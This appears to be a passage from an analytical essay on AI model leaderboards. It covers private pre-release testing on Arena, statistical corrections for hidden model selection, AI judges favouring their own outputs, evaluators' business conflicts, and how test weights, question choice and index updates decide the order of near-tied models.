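| Identical copies got different ratings | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
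| Only a few preferred developers can test many versions | Any developer can, if there is capacity. Cohere had nine models tested before release in early 2025, at least twice as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | LMArena published it on 1 March 2024 |
| Some developers' models appear in far more battles | LMArena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users |

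The first disagreement is mostly about how models are labeled. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena is right that the difference in ratings between identical copies of a model is noise, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its best result gains from that noise.

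The size of the gain depends on how much the tested versions differ. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the factors above, these gains imply typical differences between versions of 65 and 27 points. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point gain implies a difference of about 5 points, roughly what luck alone would produce after 3,000 votes. LMArena simulated identical submissions, according to its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, so its estimate excludes any gain from finding a version that voters actually prefer.

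LMArena considers the part of the gain that reflects real quality legitimate, because a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. Suppose luck and real differences in quality each contribute a typical spread of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above average, and about 14 of those points will be real. A reader who wants to know which released model voters prefer has no reason to object to the real half. But a rival with equally good candidates and only one entry can't use leaderboard scores to choose among them, so it may rank lower because it tested fewer versions.

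New votes gradually remove the half of the gain that came from luck. LMArena used to announce a rating after 2,000 votes, including those cast before release. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until another 2,000 votes came in. If all votes count equally, half of the gain from luck remains when the label is removed. A developer that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the label, even though picking the best of 10 produces about two-thirds as much gain from luck as picking the best of 50.

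The dispute over equal access is harder to settle. LMArena had a published policy, but it promised to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, which suggests that some developers didn't know about the option or couldn't use it.

The critics also had an interest, since eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at Cohere Labs. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models there. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposes that LMArena release all its data, so that no developer has more than another. Arena could still work after such a release because visitors keep writing new prompts, but releasing all the data from a fixed private test would ruin it.

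The version on the leaderboard also didn't have to be the one people could use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a variant tuned for conversation that differed from the public release. By April 2026, the policy of Arena (formerly LMArena) required developers to confirm in writing that the two versions were identical (Arena, 2026). If the model wasn't public within two weeks of its score, Arena would remove it until it could test the public version.

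### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden tries it would take before luck could plausibly explain a published lead.

Yang and Chen first divide a model's lead over its rival by the lead's standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Without hidden tries, a result above 1.645 would occur less than 5% of the time if the leading model were no better than its rival. They checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different organisations on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six public tests. Only three leads exceeded 1.645. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, so for most pairs the lead was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better,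 even assuming no hidden tries.

This is less serious for leaderboards than it sounds, because neighbours are bound to be close with 395 models in the data, and the finding doesn't apply to models that are far apart. But it does mean that moving up one place on a crowded leaderboard is usually no evidence of a better model.

For the few leads that passed, Yang and Chen asked what would happen if the developer had secretly tried 27 versions, as many as Meta tried on Chatbot Arena. The required lead depends on how similar the versions are. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, luck affects their scores in similar ways, so the developer gains less by choosing the best one. Correlation measures this similarity, and it equals 1 when the versions' scores rise and fall together exactly.

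With 27 tries and no assumption about correlation, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.90 standard errors. If every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.56, the threshold is 2.68, and at 0.86 it is 2.31. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors, which passes the ordinary threshold of 1.645 but not the 2.68 required for 27 tries at a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, its lead could still pass with up to 17 hidden tries, or only eight after Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in their estimates. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed under every adjustment in their main audit.

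Nobody knows how many versions these developers tried in private, and the figure of 27 may be far too high. But organisations often submit more than one model even in public. The leaderboard's history contains 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. Of those organisations, 68% submitted at least two models and 3.2% submitted at least 27.

In the audit, Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and averaged their scores on two tests with equal weight. One test had 14,042 questions and the other 1,319, and the smaller one caused 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions had a correlation of 0.90 when all the questions counted equally, but only 0.46 on the average of the two tests. The second figure rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger test as the random element, so the result depends on what is assumed to vary by chance.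 Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives 15% of its weight to 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and the same weight to 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. A developer that chose among similar versions by their index scores would probably be choosing partly by luck on the smaller tests.

A fixed test still leaves less room to gain from repeated tries than Chatbot Arena does. In Arena data on 52 models, Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same developer, because different voters judge each model. The top model's lead was 2.47 standard errors, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for 27 tries.

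The Artificial Analysis index's margin of ±1 point corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 points. If a developer could have 10 equally good versions scored and publish only the best result, luck between runs would add about 0.8 points, which is most of Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. Whether a developer could do this depends on how many versions the index maker will score for it before release.

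### Judges with a taste for their own work

Some evaluators also sell training data or testing services to the companies they rank. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that this can distort a private ranking in two ways. The evaluator has a financial reason to design tests that show its clients' models at their best. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the people who write training data for a client may later judge that client's model and prefer answers that resemble their own.

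To estimate the second effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two evaluation companies, using GPT-4o in place of the first company's human annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the second's. GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers fine-tuned model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, had both models respond to 805 new queries, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better response to each.

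| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (wrote A's training answers) | 50.7% | 49.3% | A by 7 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (wrote B's training answers) | 39.1% | 60.9% | B by 81 points |

The judges' disagreement is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how biased each judge was. If the models were equally good, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude was strongly biased. If model B should have won 55% of the time, each judge favoured its own pupil by about 6 percentage points. A neutral third judge could have helped distinguish these possibilities.

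The simulation may also overstate how large the problem is with human annotators. A single AI model has fairly consistent preferences, whereas a company's annotators will disagree with one another. The company can also assign different people to training and testing. The effect matters much less when a program checks the answers, as in AutomationBench-AA.

The simulation applies more directly to tests with AI judges, though. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model to compare AA-Briefcase submissions, with one judge drawn from the panel for each comparison. Suppose the Claude judge picks Claude's work 60% of the time when a neutral judge would pick it half the time. If it were the only judge, Claude models would gain about 70 Elo points, or 0.5 points on the index. With two neutral judges also on the panel, they would gain about 23 Elo points, or 0.2 points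 on the index. Even the smaller estimate is somewhat high, because pairwise comparisons determine only part of the rating.

If the GPT judge were equally partial, the two biases would cancel whenever Claude met GPT, but a Kimi or DeepSeek model would have no judge biased in its favour. Artificial Analysis has looked for this kind of favouritism before. It extensively checked a Gemini judge for another test and found no preference for Gemini's own work, according to the notes for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast with the company's founders.

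### Evaluators and their customers

Bansal and Maini's main example of an evaluator with a financial conflict is Scale AI, whose SEAL leaderboards ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both companies were its customers. The conflict grew a few months after their paper, when Meta announced in June 2025 that it was paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI (Fortune, 2025). Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale AI's board.

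Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale AI intended to keep operating independently. The lack of votes limits Meta's control, but Meta still gained a large financial interest in a company that ranks its models against competitors'. OpenAI's finance chief first said OpenAI would keep working with Scale AI. Within days, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) described OpenAI's withdrawal and a wider concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development. That concern was about the rivals' training data, not the leaderboards, but Scale AI handled both.

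Arena's commercial interests are closer to the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). Sacra's investor analysis, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, describes AI labs as paying customers for private evaluations and counts more than 300 pre-release tests. A developer that pays for more tests has more versions to choose from, so it can gain an advantage even if Arena alters no votes.

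Artificial Analysis also sells to AI developers. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith told Latent Space in January that it earns money by selling reports and data to businesses that use AI, and private benchmarking to companies that build it. "No one pays to be on the website," he said. In its year-end report, *State of AI*, the company advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter to AI labs and businesses. The company also offers "AI Launch Support", promising developers performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation".

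A developer can therefore pay Artificial Analysis for help in presenting a model that Artificial Analysis also ranks. This gives the company a reason to keep developers happy, though its ranking can still be honest. Customers would also have an advantage if private benchmarking ever included the index's own private tests, because they could use those tests to choose among versions of a model before release and non-customers couldn't.

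Another risk is that a developer may give the index maker early access through a private connection to a model that isn't the one the public later gets. Hill-Smith described Artificial Analysis's "mystery shopper" policy for dealing with this. The company registers accounts that don't use its own web domain and runs its intelligence and speed tests through them, so the developer can't tell who is testing. It tells developers about the policy, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

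The policy should catch a developer that serves a much better model to the index maker than to everyone else, but it is less reliable for small differences. If each index score has a margin of ±1 point, the difference between two runs has a margin of about ±1.4, so a secret boost of one point could be mistaken for noise. A developer that logged AA-Briefcase tasks during the first run could also look for the same text in requests from any account and send those requests to the better model. Fresh questions would prevent this. Anonymous accounts may also have to accept a developer's standard terms, so the index maker might have to give up a special no-retention agreement to stay anonymous.

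Much of this account comes from a friendly interview with the founders. Artificial Analysis lists the host, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, among its backers. The company also works with developers on new tests. In November it helped launch an evaluation by Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That test isn't part of the index. Hill-Smith had said in January that such partnerships needed care, but that the company was comfortable with them "with the right disclosure".

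### Telling a conflict of interest from bias

These business ties create conflicts of interest, which give an evaluator a reason to favour someone, but none of them proves that a ranking is biased. Some incentives also discourage bias. An index maker that sells to every leading developer gains little by favouring one customer over another, though favouring customers in general would mainly hurt smaller developers that buy nothing. The index maker also sells to businesses that want accurate advice and would have little use for a ranking that developers could buy.

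Letting developers grade their own models may be worse, because a developer has a stronger conflict of interest than an evaluator with many customers. Hill-Smith said that Artificial Analysis began running tests itself because developers each prompted their models differently. Google, for example, had given its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model 32 worked examples in every topic to beat GPT-4's score on one test.

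Outsiders could look for bias by comparing a developer's results before and after it starts doing business with an evaluator. Suppose a developer's models score 2 points lower on the evaluator's private tests than on similar independent tests. The developer then becomes a customer, and its next models score 3 points higher on the private tests than on the independent ones. Over the same period, the models of developers that bought nothing go from 2 points lower to 1 point lower. Relative to the independent tests, the customer has gained 5 points and the others 1, so the general trend doesn't explain 4 points of the customer's gain.

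A customer's better results on the private tests could come from favouritism, from what it learned about the tests through its purchases, or from improvement at the kind of work they measure. If several new customers suddenly gained on the private tests but not the public ones, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than a contract alone. To check for this pattern, outsiders need to know who paid and when. Epoch AI's list names its clients and gives a year for each project, which is about the minimum required.

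## How far the choice of tests and weights decides who comes first

Even an index maker with no favourites has to choose the tests and weights, and when two models are close, those choices decide which comes first. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, six different models lead at least one of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and GPT-6 Astra leads Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 4 Argon leads AutomationBench-AA, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full leads GDP.pdf. Any of the six would come first overall if a test it leads were given enough weight.

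### How much weight would have to move

Opus leads Astra by 58 points to 57. If the index maker moves t percentage points of weight from test A to test B, Opus's lead changes by

t × (Opus's lead on B − Opus's lead on A) / 100

Opus beats Astra by 4 points on HLE-Diamond (68% to 64%) and trails by 11 on CritPt (61% to 72%). Each point of weight moved from HLE-Diamond to CritPt therefore reduces Opus's overall lead by 0.15 points. Moving 6.7 points of weight would produce a tie, with HLE-Diamond at 3.3% and CritPt at 16.7%. Few readers could explain why the official weights of 10% each are better than these.

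However, this calculation mixes two effort settings. Astra's 72% on CritPt comes from a run at high effort, while its index score of 57, like Opus's 58, is for maximum effort. More effort doesn't always help on this test. For an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 32.9% at high effort, 35.7% at the next setting up and 35.4% at maximum. If Astra scored 69% at maximum effort, a tie would require moving 8.3 points of weight from HLE-Diamond to CritPt. If it scored below 67%, even moving all of HLE-Diamond's weight wouldn't close a one-point gap.

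At maximum effort, Opus leads by 4 points on FrontierCode and Astra leads by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Closing the overall gap by shifting weight between these two tests would take 12.5 percentage points, leaving FrontierCode with only 2.5%. An index maker would have trouble defending this much more drastic change.

The totals are also rounded, so the true gap between 58 and 57 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. If it is almost zero, a tiny change in the weights would reverse the order. If it is almost two points, Opus would stay ahead even if all of HLE-Diamond's weight moved to CritPt, because that would close the gap by at most 1.5 points.

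Models further down the ranking need much bigger changes in the weights to tie with Opus. The table shows how much weight a rival's strong test would need for a tie if the weights of the other eight tests shrank in proportion.

| Rival | Points behind Opus | Test on which it beats Opus | Lead on that test | Current weight | Weight needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | CritPt | 11 | 10% | 18% |
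| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | CritPt | 8 | 10% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | AutomationBench-AA | 10 (assumed) | 5% | 47% |

Gemini has 50 points, the highest score of any model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. It would tie with Opus only if the office automation test made up almost half of the index. Even if Gemini beat Opus by 20 points on that test, the test would need a weight of 32% for a tie. The index maker can therefore choose whether Opus or Astra comes first, but can put Gemini first only by making the index obviously lopsided.

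In the published scores, Opus's one-point lead comes from five of the nine tests, which make up half of the index. On the other four, HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, Astra is ahead by 0.7 index points, or somewhat less if its CritPt score is lower at maximum effort, so Opus must be about 1.7 points ahead on the five. Private tests account for 35 of the 50 percentage points of weight in those five. Whether Opus deserves first place therefore depends mainly on how good the private tests AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience are.

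### Giving every category the same weight

Even when every category has equal weight, as in version 5, where each gets 25%, the weight of each test depends on how the index maker groups the tests. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis's methodology, version 4.0 also weighted four categories equally, version 4.1 gave 34% to agents and 18% to general ability, and version 4.2 gave 30% to each of those. In version 5, GDP.pdf moved from the general category to knowledge work. If it had stayed, individual tests would have had different weights under the same 25% rule.

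The index maker also chooses which score to take from each test. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA in September with partial credit, but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows without breaking a guardrail. Both figures reasonably measure skill at office automation. At a 5% weight, the first would add 3.4 points to the index and the second 2.1.

### When the weights hardly matter

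No choice of weights can put a model ahead of a rival that beats it on every test. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models at running a simulated online clothes shop. Its composite score gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability (shipping orders on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (continuing to attend to the shop). The paper reports that the ranking is stable under other weightings.

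Changing the weights can change only the order of the fifth and sixth models, because the other five rank the same on business results as on reliability, and all seven have perfect continuity. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the best business score (0.614) and the best reliability score (0.852), followed on both by Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, in that order. Muse Spark 1.2 is last on both. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in fifth place, makes more money than GPT-5.6 Sol but is less reliable. Sol would overtake it if the weight on reliability rose above 31% and the weight on business results fell to match.

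The order of the models is robust, but the finding that people outscore every model depends on the weights. Human experts scored 0.708 overall against DeepSeek's 0.700 because their higher reliability (0.944) outweighed their slightly worse business results (0.599). If reliability counted for less than about 12.6% of the overall score, and business results for correspondingly more, DeepSeek would score higher.

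### Crowded tops and overlapping tests

The Open LLM Leaderboard looks like a case where weights shouldn't matter, because its six tests overlap so much. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured the overlap across 4,576 models. Their method splits the differences between models into independent components and computes

effective dimensions = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²)

where each p is the share of the variation that one component explains. If all six components explained equal shares, the result would be 6. On this leaderboard, the first component explains about 76% and the result is only 1.7. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Averaging both gives roughly a third of the weight to what is nearly a single measurement.

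When Sha and Zhao drew the weights at random, the leader changed in 38% of cases. The model that came first with equal weights was only 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics test. Tests can separate strong models from weak ones in the same way but rank different strong models first. Some random weights are too extreme for any index maker to choose, so reasonable alternatives would probably change the leader less than 38% of the time.

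Similar models are also harder to rank with a single number because those that are better at one test can tend to be worse at another. Across the whole leaderboard, models that do well on MATH tend to do well on MuSR, a reasoning test, with a correlation of about 0.5. Much of this correlation comes from size, because bigger models are better at both. Among a selected group of 188 models, the correlation is −0.64.

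In that group, no average can represent both skills well. If two tests have a correlation of ρ, the best that any composite can do is to have a correlation with each of them of

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two tests correlate at ρ = 0.5, an index that weights their standardized scores equally has a correlation of 0.87 with each, so one number can represent both fairly well. For MATH and MuSR, where ρ = −0.64, that figure is only 0.42. Giving MATH more weight would raise the index's correlation with MATH but lower its correlation with MuSR, so the choice of weights determines which skill the index reflects less. Sha and Zhao caution that the negative correlation is specific to this group of models.

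Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a compatible result with more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They compared six accounts of how the tests are related, and favoured one with a general ability that affects every test plus a separate ability for each. Changing the weights does little to the general part, so models far apart in general ability keep their order, but it has much more effect on the order of models with similar general ability and different specialities.

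They also found that a model's contributor accounts for about 9% of the variation relevant to its rank, more than its architecture does. The figure also reflects differences in training and documentation that the leaderboard doesn't record, so it isn't evidence of favouritism.

### Changing the questions instead of the weights

The choice of questions within a test can also affect the ranking. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied this effect on five public tests. They looked for questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another family of equal ability. They then kept the half of each test's questions that showed the least favouritism, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid choosing questions that happened to suit the models being ranked,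 they selected the questions using models from one set of owners and ranked models from another.

The overall rankings barely changed, with 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switching places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched in four of the five tests. At 47%, the original order predicts the new order barely better than chance.

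Shorter tests are noisier, so some of these reversals would happen with any half of the questions. Zheng and Yang checked this with 1,000 random selections of the same length and mix. On the same four tests, the typical random half reversed 11% to 25% of the close pairs. Choosing questions by favouritism roughly doubled or tripled the number of reversals on three of them, with a smaller increase on BBH. On the fifth test, WinoGrande, random halves reversed 35% of the close pairs and the half chosen by favouritism reversed 34%.

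The study shows that two reasonable versions of a test can rank nearly tied models differently. It doesn't show that ordinary tests are biased toward a particular family, such as Llama, because no family gained consistently across the tests. The study looked at open models on single tests, and an average of nine tests should be steadier. Still, an equally reasonable set of questions could reverse a gap as small as Opus's one-point lead over Astra.

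### Dropping the questions that leading models solve

Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 CritPt problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Because the models' results determined which problems it removed, the rule may favour some of those models.

Removing the 30 problems that all seven models solved can't change their order on this test, because each model loses the same number of correct answers. But with 40 problems instead of 70, every gap between them in percentage points grows by a factor of 1.75. When comparing these models, a 10% weight on the 40 hard problems therefore has the same effect as a 17.5% weight on all 70.

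If Opus and Astra can both solve all 30 removed problems, Astra's 11-point lead on the hard problems would be 6.3 points on the full set. At the same 10% weight, using the full set would have given Astra about 0.5 fewer index points relative to Opus. The filter would therefore have narrowed Opus's overall lead by an amount equal to about half of what remains, without any change to the test's official weight.

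The rule favors models outside the seven. Suppose one of the seven and a newcomer each solve 24 of the 40 hard problems, but the newcomer gets 3 of the 30 easier ones wrong. The older model leads by 77% to 73% on the full test, but the two tie at 60% on the hard subset because the filter removed the easier problems, on which the newcomer was weaker.

Luck also affects which problems stay in the test. A problem counted as too easy only if the seven models solved it in all 35 attempts. If each model has a 99% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is still about a 30% chance that at least one attempt fails and the problem stays in. If Artificial Analysis used the same attempts to score the seven models, those failures would make their scores slightly too low. On such problems that stay in, the models would appear to fail about 3.4% of the time instead of 1%.

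Filtering by difficulty is defensible because a problem that every leading model solves doesn't help to compare them. But the filtered test covers only the hardest part of the subject, and a reader who works mostly on easier physics might prefer the scores on all 70 problems.

### The accusation about version 4.1.1

In August 2026, a Reddit user accused Artificial Analysis of changing weights to keep Claude ahead of an open-source model, according to Daily News' *Reddit User Accuses Artificial Analysis of Manipulating LLM Index Weights*. The accusation concerned the Agentic Index, a separate ranking for models that carry out tasks with tools, and two of its tests, GDPval-AA (professional work in 44 occupations) and τ³-Banking (customer support at a bank). After the update to version 4.1.1, the open model lost first place, although it led by 8% on τ³-Banking and Claude Opus led by only 5%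 on GDPval-AA.

An 8-point lead on one test doesn't necessarily outweigh a 5-point deficit on another. If only these two tests count, and w is the share of the weight on τ³-Banking, the open model comes first when

8w > 5(1 − w)

which means that w must be more than 5/13, or 38.5%. The weights Artificial Analysis had announced in June for its main index were 20% for GDPval-AA and 14% for τ³-Banking, so τ³-Banking had 41% of the pair's weight. If the Agentic Index used the same proportions, the open model should have led by about 0.35 points. On its face, this supports the accusation.

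But a lead of 0.35 points is too small to support that conclusion. The figures of 8 and 5 are presumably rounded. If the leads were really 7.5 and 5.5 points, Claude would win by 0.15 with the same weights. It is also unclear from the summary whether the 5% is a lead in points or a percentage of an Elo rating, which would be a different number on the index's scale. The Agentic Index may also have included other tests.

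There is also no sign that the weights changed. The methodology's version history lists no weight changes for version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said the update made minor changes to its graders. One newer language model replaced three older ones to check answers on three tests. τ³-Banking moved to its makers' latest version, which had corrected mistakes in grading conversations where an agent recovered from a problem. Either the new tasks or the new grading could have changed the order of two models with scores this close.

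Artificial Analysis wrote that most scores on the main index moved by less than a point. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Claude Opus 5 remained first with 63, up from 61 at its launch in July. Allowing for rounding, it rose by at least one point, so it may have gained more than most models. But it was already first, and better grading can legitimately raise a model's score if the old graders had rejected its correct answers.

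The accusation that the weights were changed has little support, but readers who watch only the weights will miss other changes that matter as much. A new grader changed one model's score by almost three points, more than the gap between first and second place in version 5.

### Two updates after GPT-6 Astra

The September updates had a much larger effect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis found that the model used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol "for similar performance" on the main index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. A commenter on a programmers' forum said both models scored 61, behind three others. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index within days and version 4.3 soon after.

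| Version | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's position |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 0 | Behind Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 4 | Second, behind Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | 6 | Tied for first with Fable 5.1 at 53 |

By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting that Astra "ties leadership" with Fable 5.1. Astra had moved from a tie with its predecessor to joint first, though the model had not changed.

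The table uses the published scores to estimate where the six points came from. For each test, it multiplies Astra's lead over Sol by the change in the test's weight between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. It converts Elo differences at the index's rate of 20 Elo points to one percentage point.

| Test | Private? | Astra's lead over Sol | Old weight | New weight | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
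| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 19 points | 0% | 10% | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | About 90 Elo | 0% | 15% | +0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience | Yes | 4 points on accuracy, 41 on non-hallucination | 12% | 15% | +0.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 9 points | 0% | 5% | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 4 points | 0% | 10% | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | No | About −45 Elo | 20% | 10% | +0.2 |
| All other changes | Mostly no | – | – | – | About +1.9 |
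| Total | | | | | +6 |

The last effect is the remainder of the six points, which could be off by a point or two because the totals are rounded. It covers the tests that Artificial Analysis removed or replaced, including τ³-Banking and an older version of Terminal-Bench. Astra probably did worse than Sol on some of them.

Every change in the table helped Astra, but private tests account for only about 1.6 of the six points. The largest contribution came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test. The public tests, which can be checked, are therefore the first place to look for signs that the September updates favoured OpenAI.

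The same test also changed the standings on a smaller index, Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which averages three tests. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 67 to 70 before the index switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the two tied at 62 afterward. When an average includes only three tests, replacing one can easily change the leader.

### The reasons Artificial Analysis gave

Artificial Analysis described version 4.2 as an early release of improvements planned for version 5, which it had been working on for months. It wanted to make the tasks harder and more realistic, add more private tests to prevent gaming, and remove GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had nearly mastered. It gave similar reasons for version 4.3 and wrote that each change "stands on its own merits".

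Some of the evidence supports this account. Artificial Analysis was already showing AA-Briefcase results on its home page in August, so the test wasn't newly designed to suit Astra. When AA-Briefcase joined the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led it, and it received more weight than any other new test. Anthropic stayed in first place in version 4.2 and again in version 5 in October. An index maker determined to put OpenAI first could have chosen tests and weights that favored the company more.

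The explanation of the timing is weaker. Artificial Analysis wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through major model launches, but that the leading models were now advancing so quickly that it had to update immediately. That is plausible, but it also means the company was deciding when to change the index while watching new models' results. A reader can't tell whether it would have acted as quickly if Astra had scored surprisingly well.

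One reader on the forum thought the old index was clearly wrong, because Astra was much better than Sol, but considered it unscientific to change the index in response. Another replied that scientists routinely find flaws in a method by looking at its results.

### Honest corrections can still favour someone

Both commenters have a point. A strange result is a good reason to examine a test, and Artificial Analysis did find real faults in some of its tests. But examining tests only when a result looks wrong is a problem, because people notice a disappointing score for a famous model more readily than a flattering one.

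Suppose two models both deserve a score of 50, and the luck of which tests are in the index moves each score up or down by 2 points with equal probability. The first model comes from a famous developer, and everyone expects it to do well. If it scores 52, the index maker sees no problem. If it scores 48, the index maker honestly looks for better tests, and the new ones again give 52 or 48 with equal probability. On average, the model scores

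½ × 52 + ½ × 50 = 51

The second model comes from an unknown developer, and nobody questions its score, so it averages 50. The famous model gains a point because it gets a second draw of tests, even though every set of tests was fair and nobody meant to help it. A developer benefits in much the same way by publishing the best of several submissions.

The example assumes that the new tests are no more accurate than the old ones. If they are more accurate, the update can bring both models' scores closer to their true values, which may be worth a small bias. People's expectations also contain information, since they may come from using the models or from other tests. But if an index's maker adjusts it until it agrees with those expectations, people can no longer use it to find out whether they are wrong.

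The accusation of bad intent and the complaint about timing need different evidence. To show intent, a critic would need something like a message in which the index maker discusses which tests would help OpenAI. A critic could show selective timing by showing that unexpected results prompt updates and expected ones don't. The September updates fit that pattern, but two updates in quick succession can't establish it, especially when the index maker had been preparing changes anyway. A fixed update schedule would remove most of the doubt.

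### What secrecy adds

Index makers can choose tests and weights just as freely when the tests are public. GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, the two tests in the August dispute, were both public. As long as the component scores are public, anyone can try other weights. With the category scores Raschka lists, Mistral Large 4's total of 26 could range from 13, if only science counted, to about 41, if only knowledge work did.

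However, reweighting works only for models with scores on the current tests. In Raschka's snapshot from 2 November, 87 of the 110 models had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 17 had a score in any of the new categories. When the tests change, older models lack scores on the new ones until the index maker runs those models again, and if a new test is private, nobody else can supply the missing scores.

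Secrecy matters more in deciding whether a test belongs in the index at all. When Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced its predecessor, critics could read both sets of tasks and argue that the new ones were too narrow, or that the old ones were better. AA-Briefcase entered with a weight of 15%, but critics could read only its grading instructions and a sample project, not the 91 tasks that count toward the score. An accountant can't find out how many of those tasks resemble accounting, so can't judge whether 15% is too much.

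Artificial Analysis describes AA-Omniscience as covering 42 topics, but a long list of topics doesn't guarantee that a test measures many different things. Sha and Zhao found that MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, from biology to economics, ranked models in nearly the same way, with an effective dimension of 1.1. The 20 categories of another test, for models that call software functions, fell into about seven groups.

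Outsiders can detect some of this overlap without seeing any questions. If two private tests always rank the models in the same order, the published scores will show it, and critics can object that the index counts the same skill twice. But scores can't show whether that skill is worth measuring. On AutomationBench-AA, for example, a model that completes every objective but breaks one guardrail gets no credit for the task. That penalty is sensible if the guardrail forbids sending confidential data to the wrong customer. If it forbids a harmless extra email, however, a careful and useful model may rank below an overly cautious one. Only someone who can read the guardrails can tell which kind the test contains.

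## What outsiders can check without seeing the questions

Outsiders can check parts of a ranking from published numbers alone, even when some of the test is private, as AutomationBench-AA's guardrails are. A cooperative owner can let them check more without revealing the questions.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Recomputing the total catches mistakes in the averaging but not a wrong component score. If Artificial Analysis overstated a model's FrontierCode result by 7 points, the index would be about one point too high, and the recomputed total would still match it.

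Rounding also creates a gap between the total a reader calculates from scores in whole percentages and the total given in whole points. The gap is typically about 0.3 points, and a full point in the worst case.

The reader also needs the right inputs, which for AA-Omniscience are accuracy and the non-hallucination rate. The headline score, which Artificial Analysis lists as 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, is a net score that rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and ignores abstentions. The index doesn't use it, and models with the same net score can differ on both inputs.

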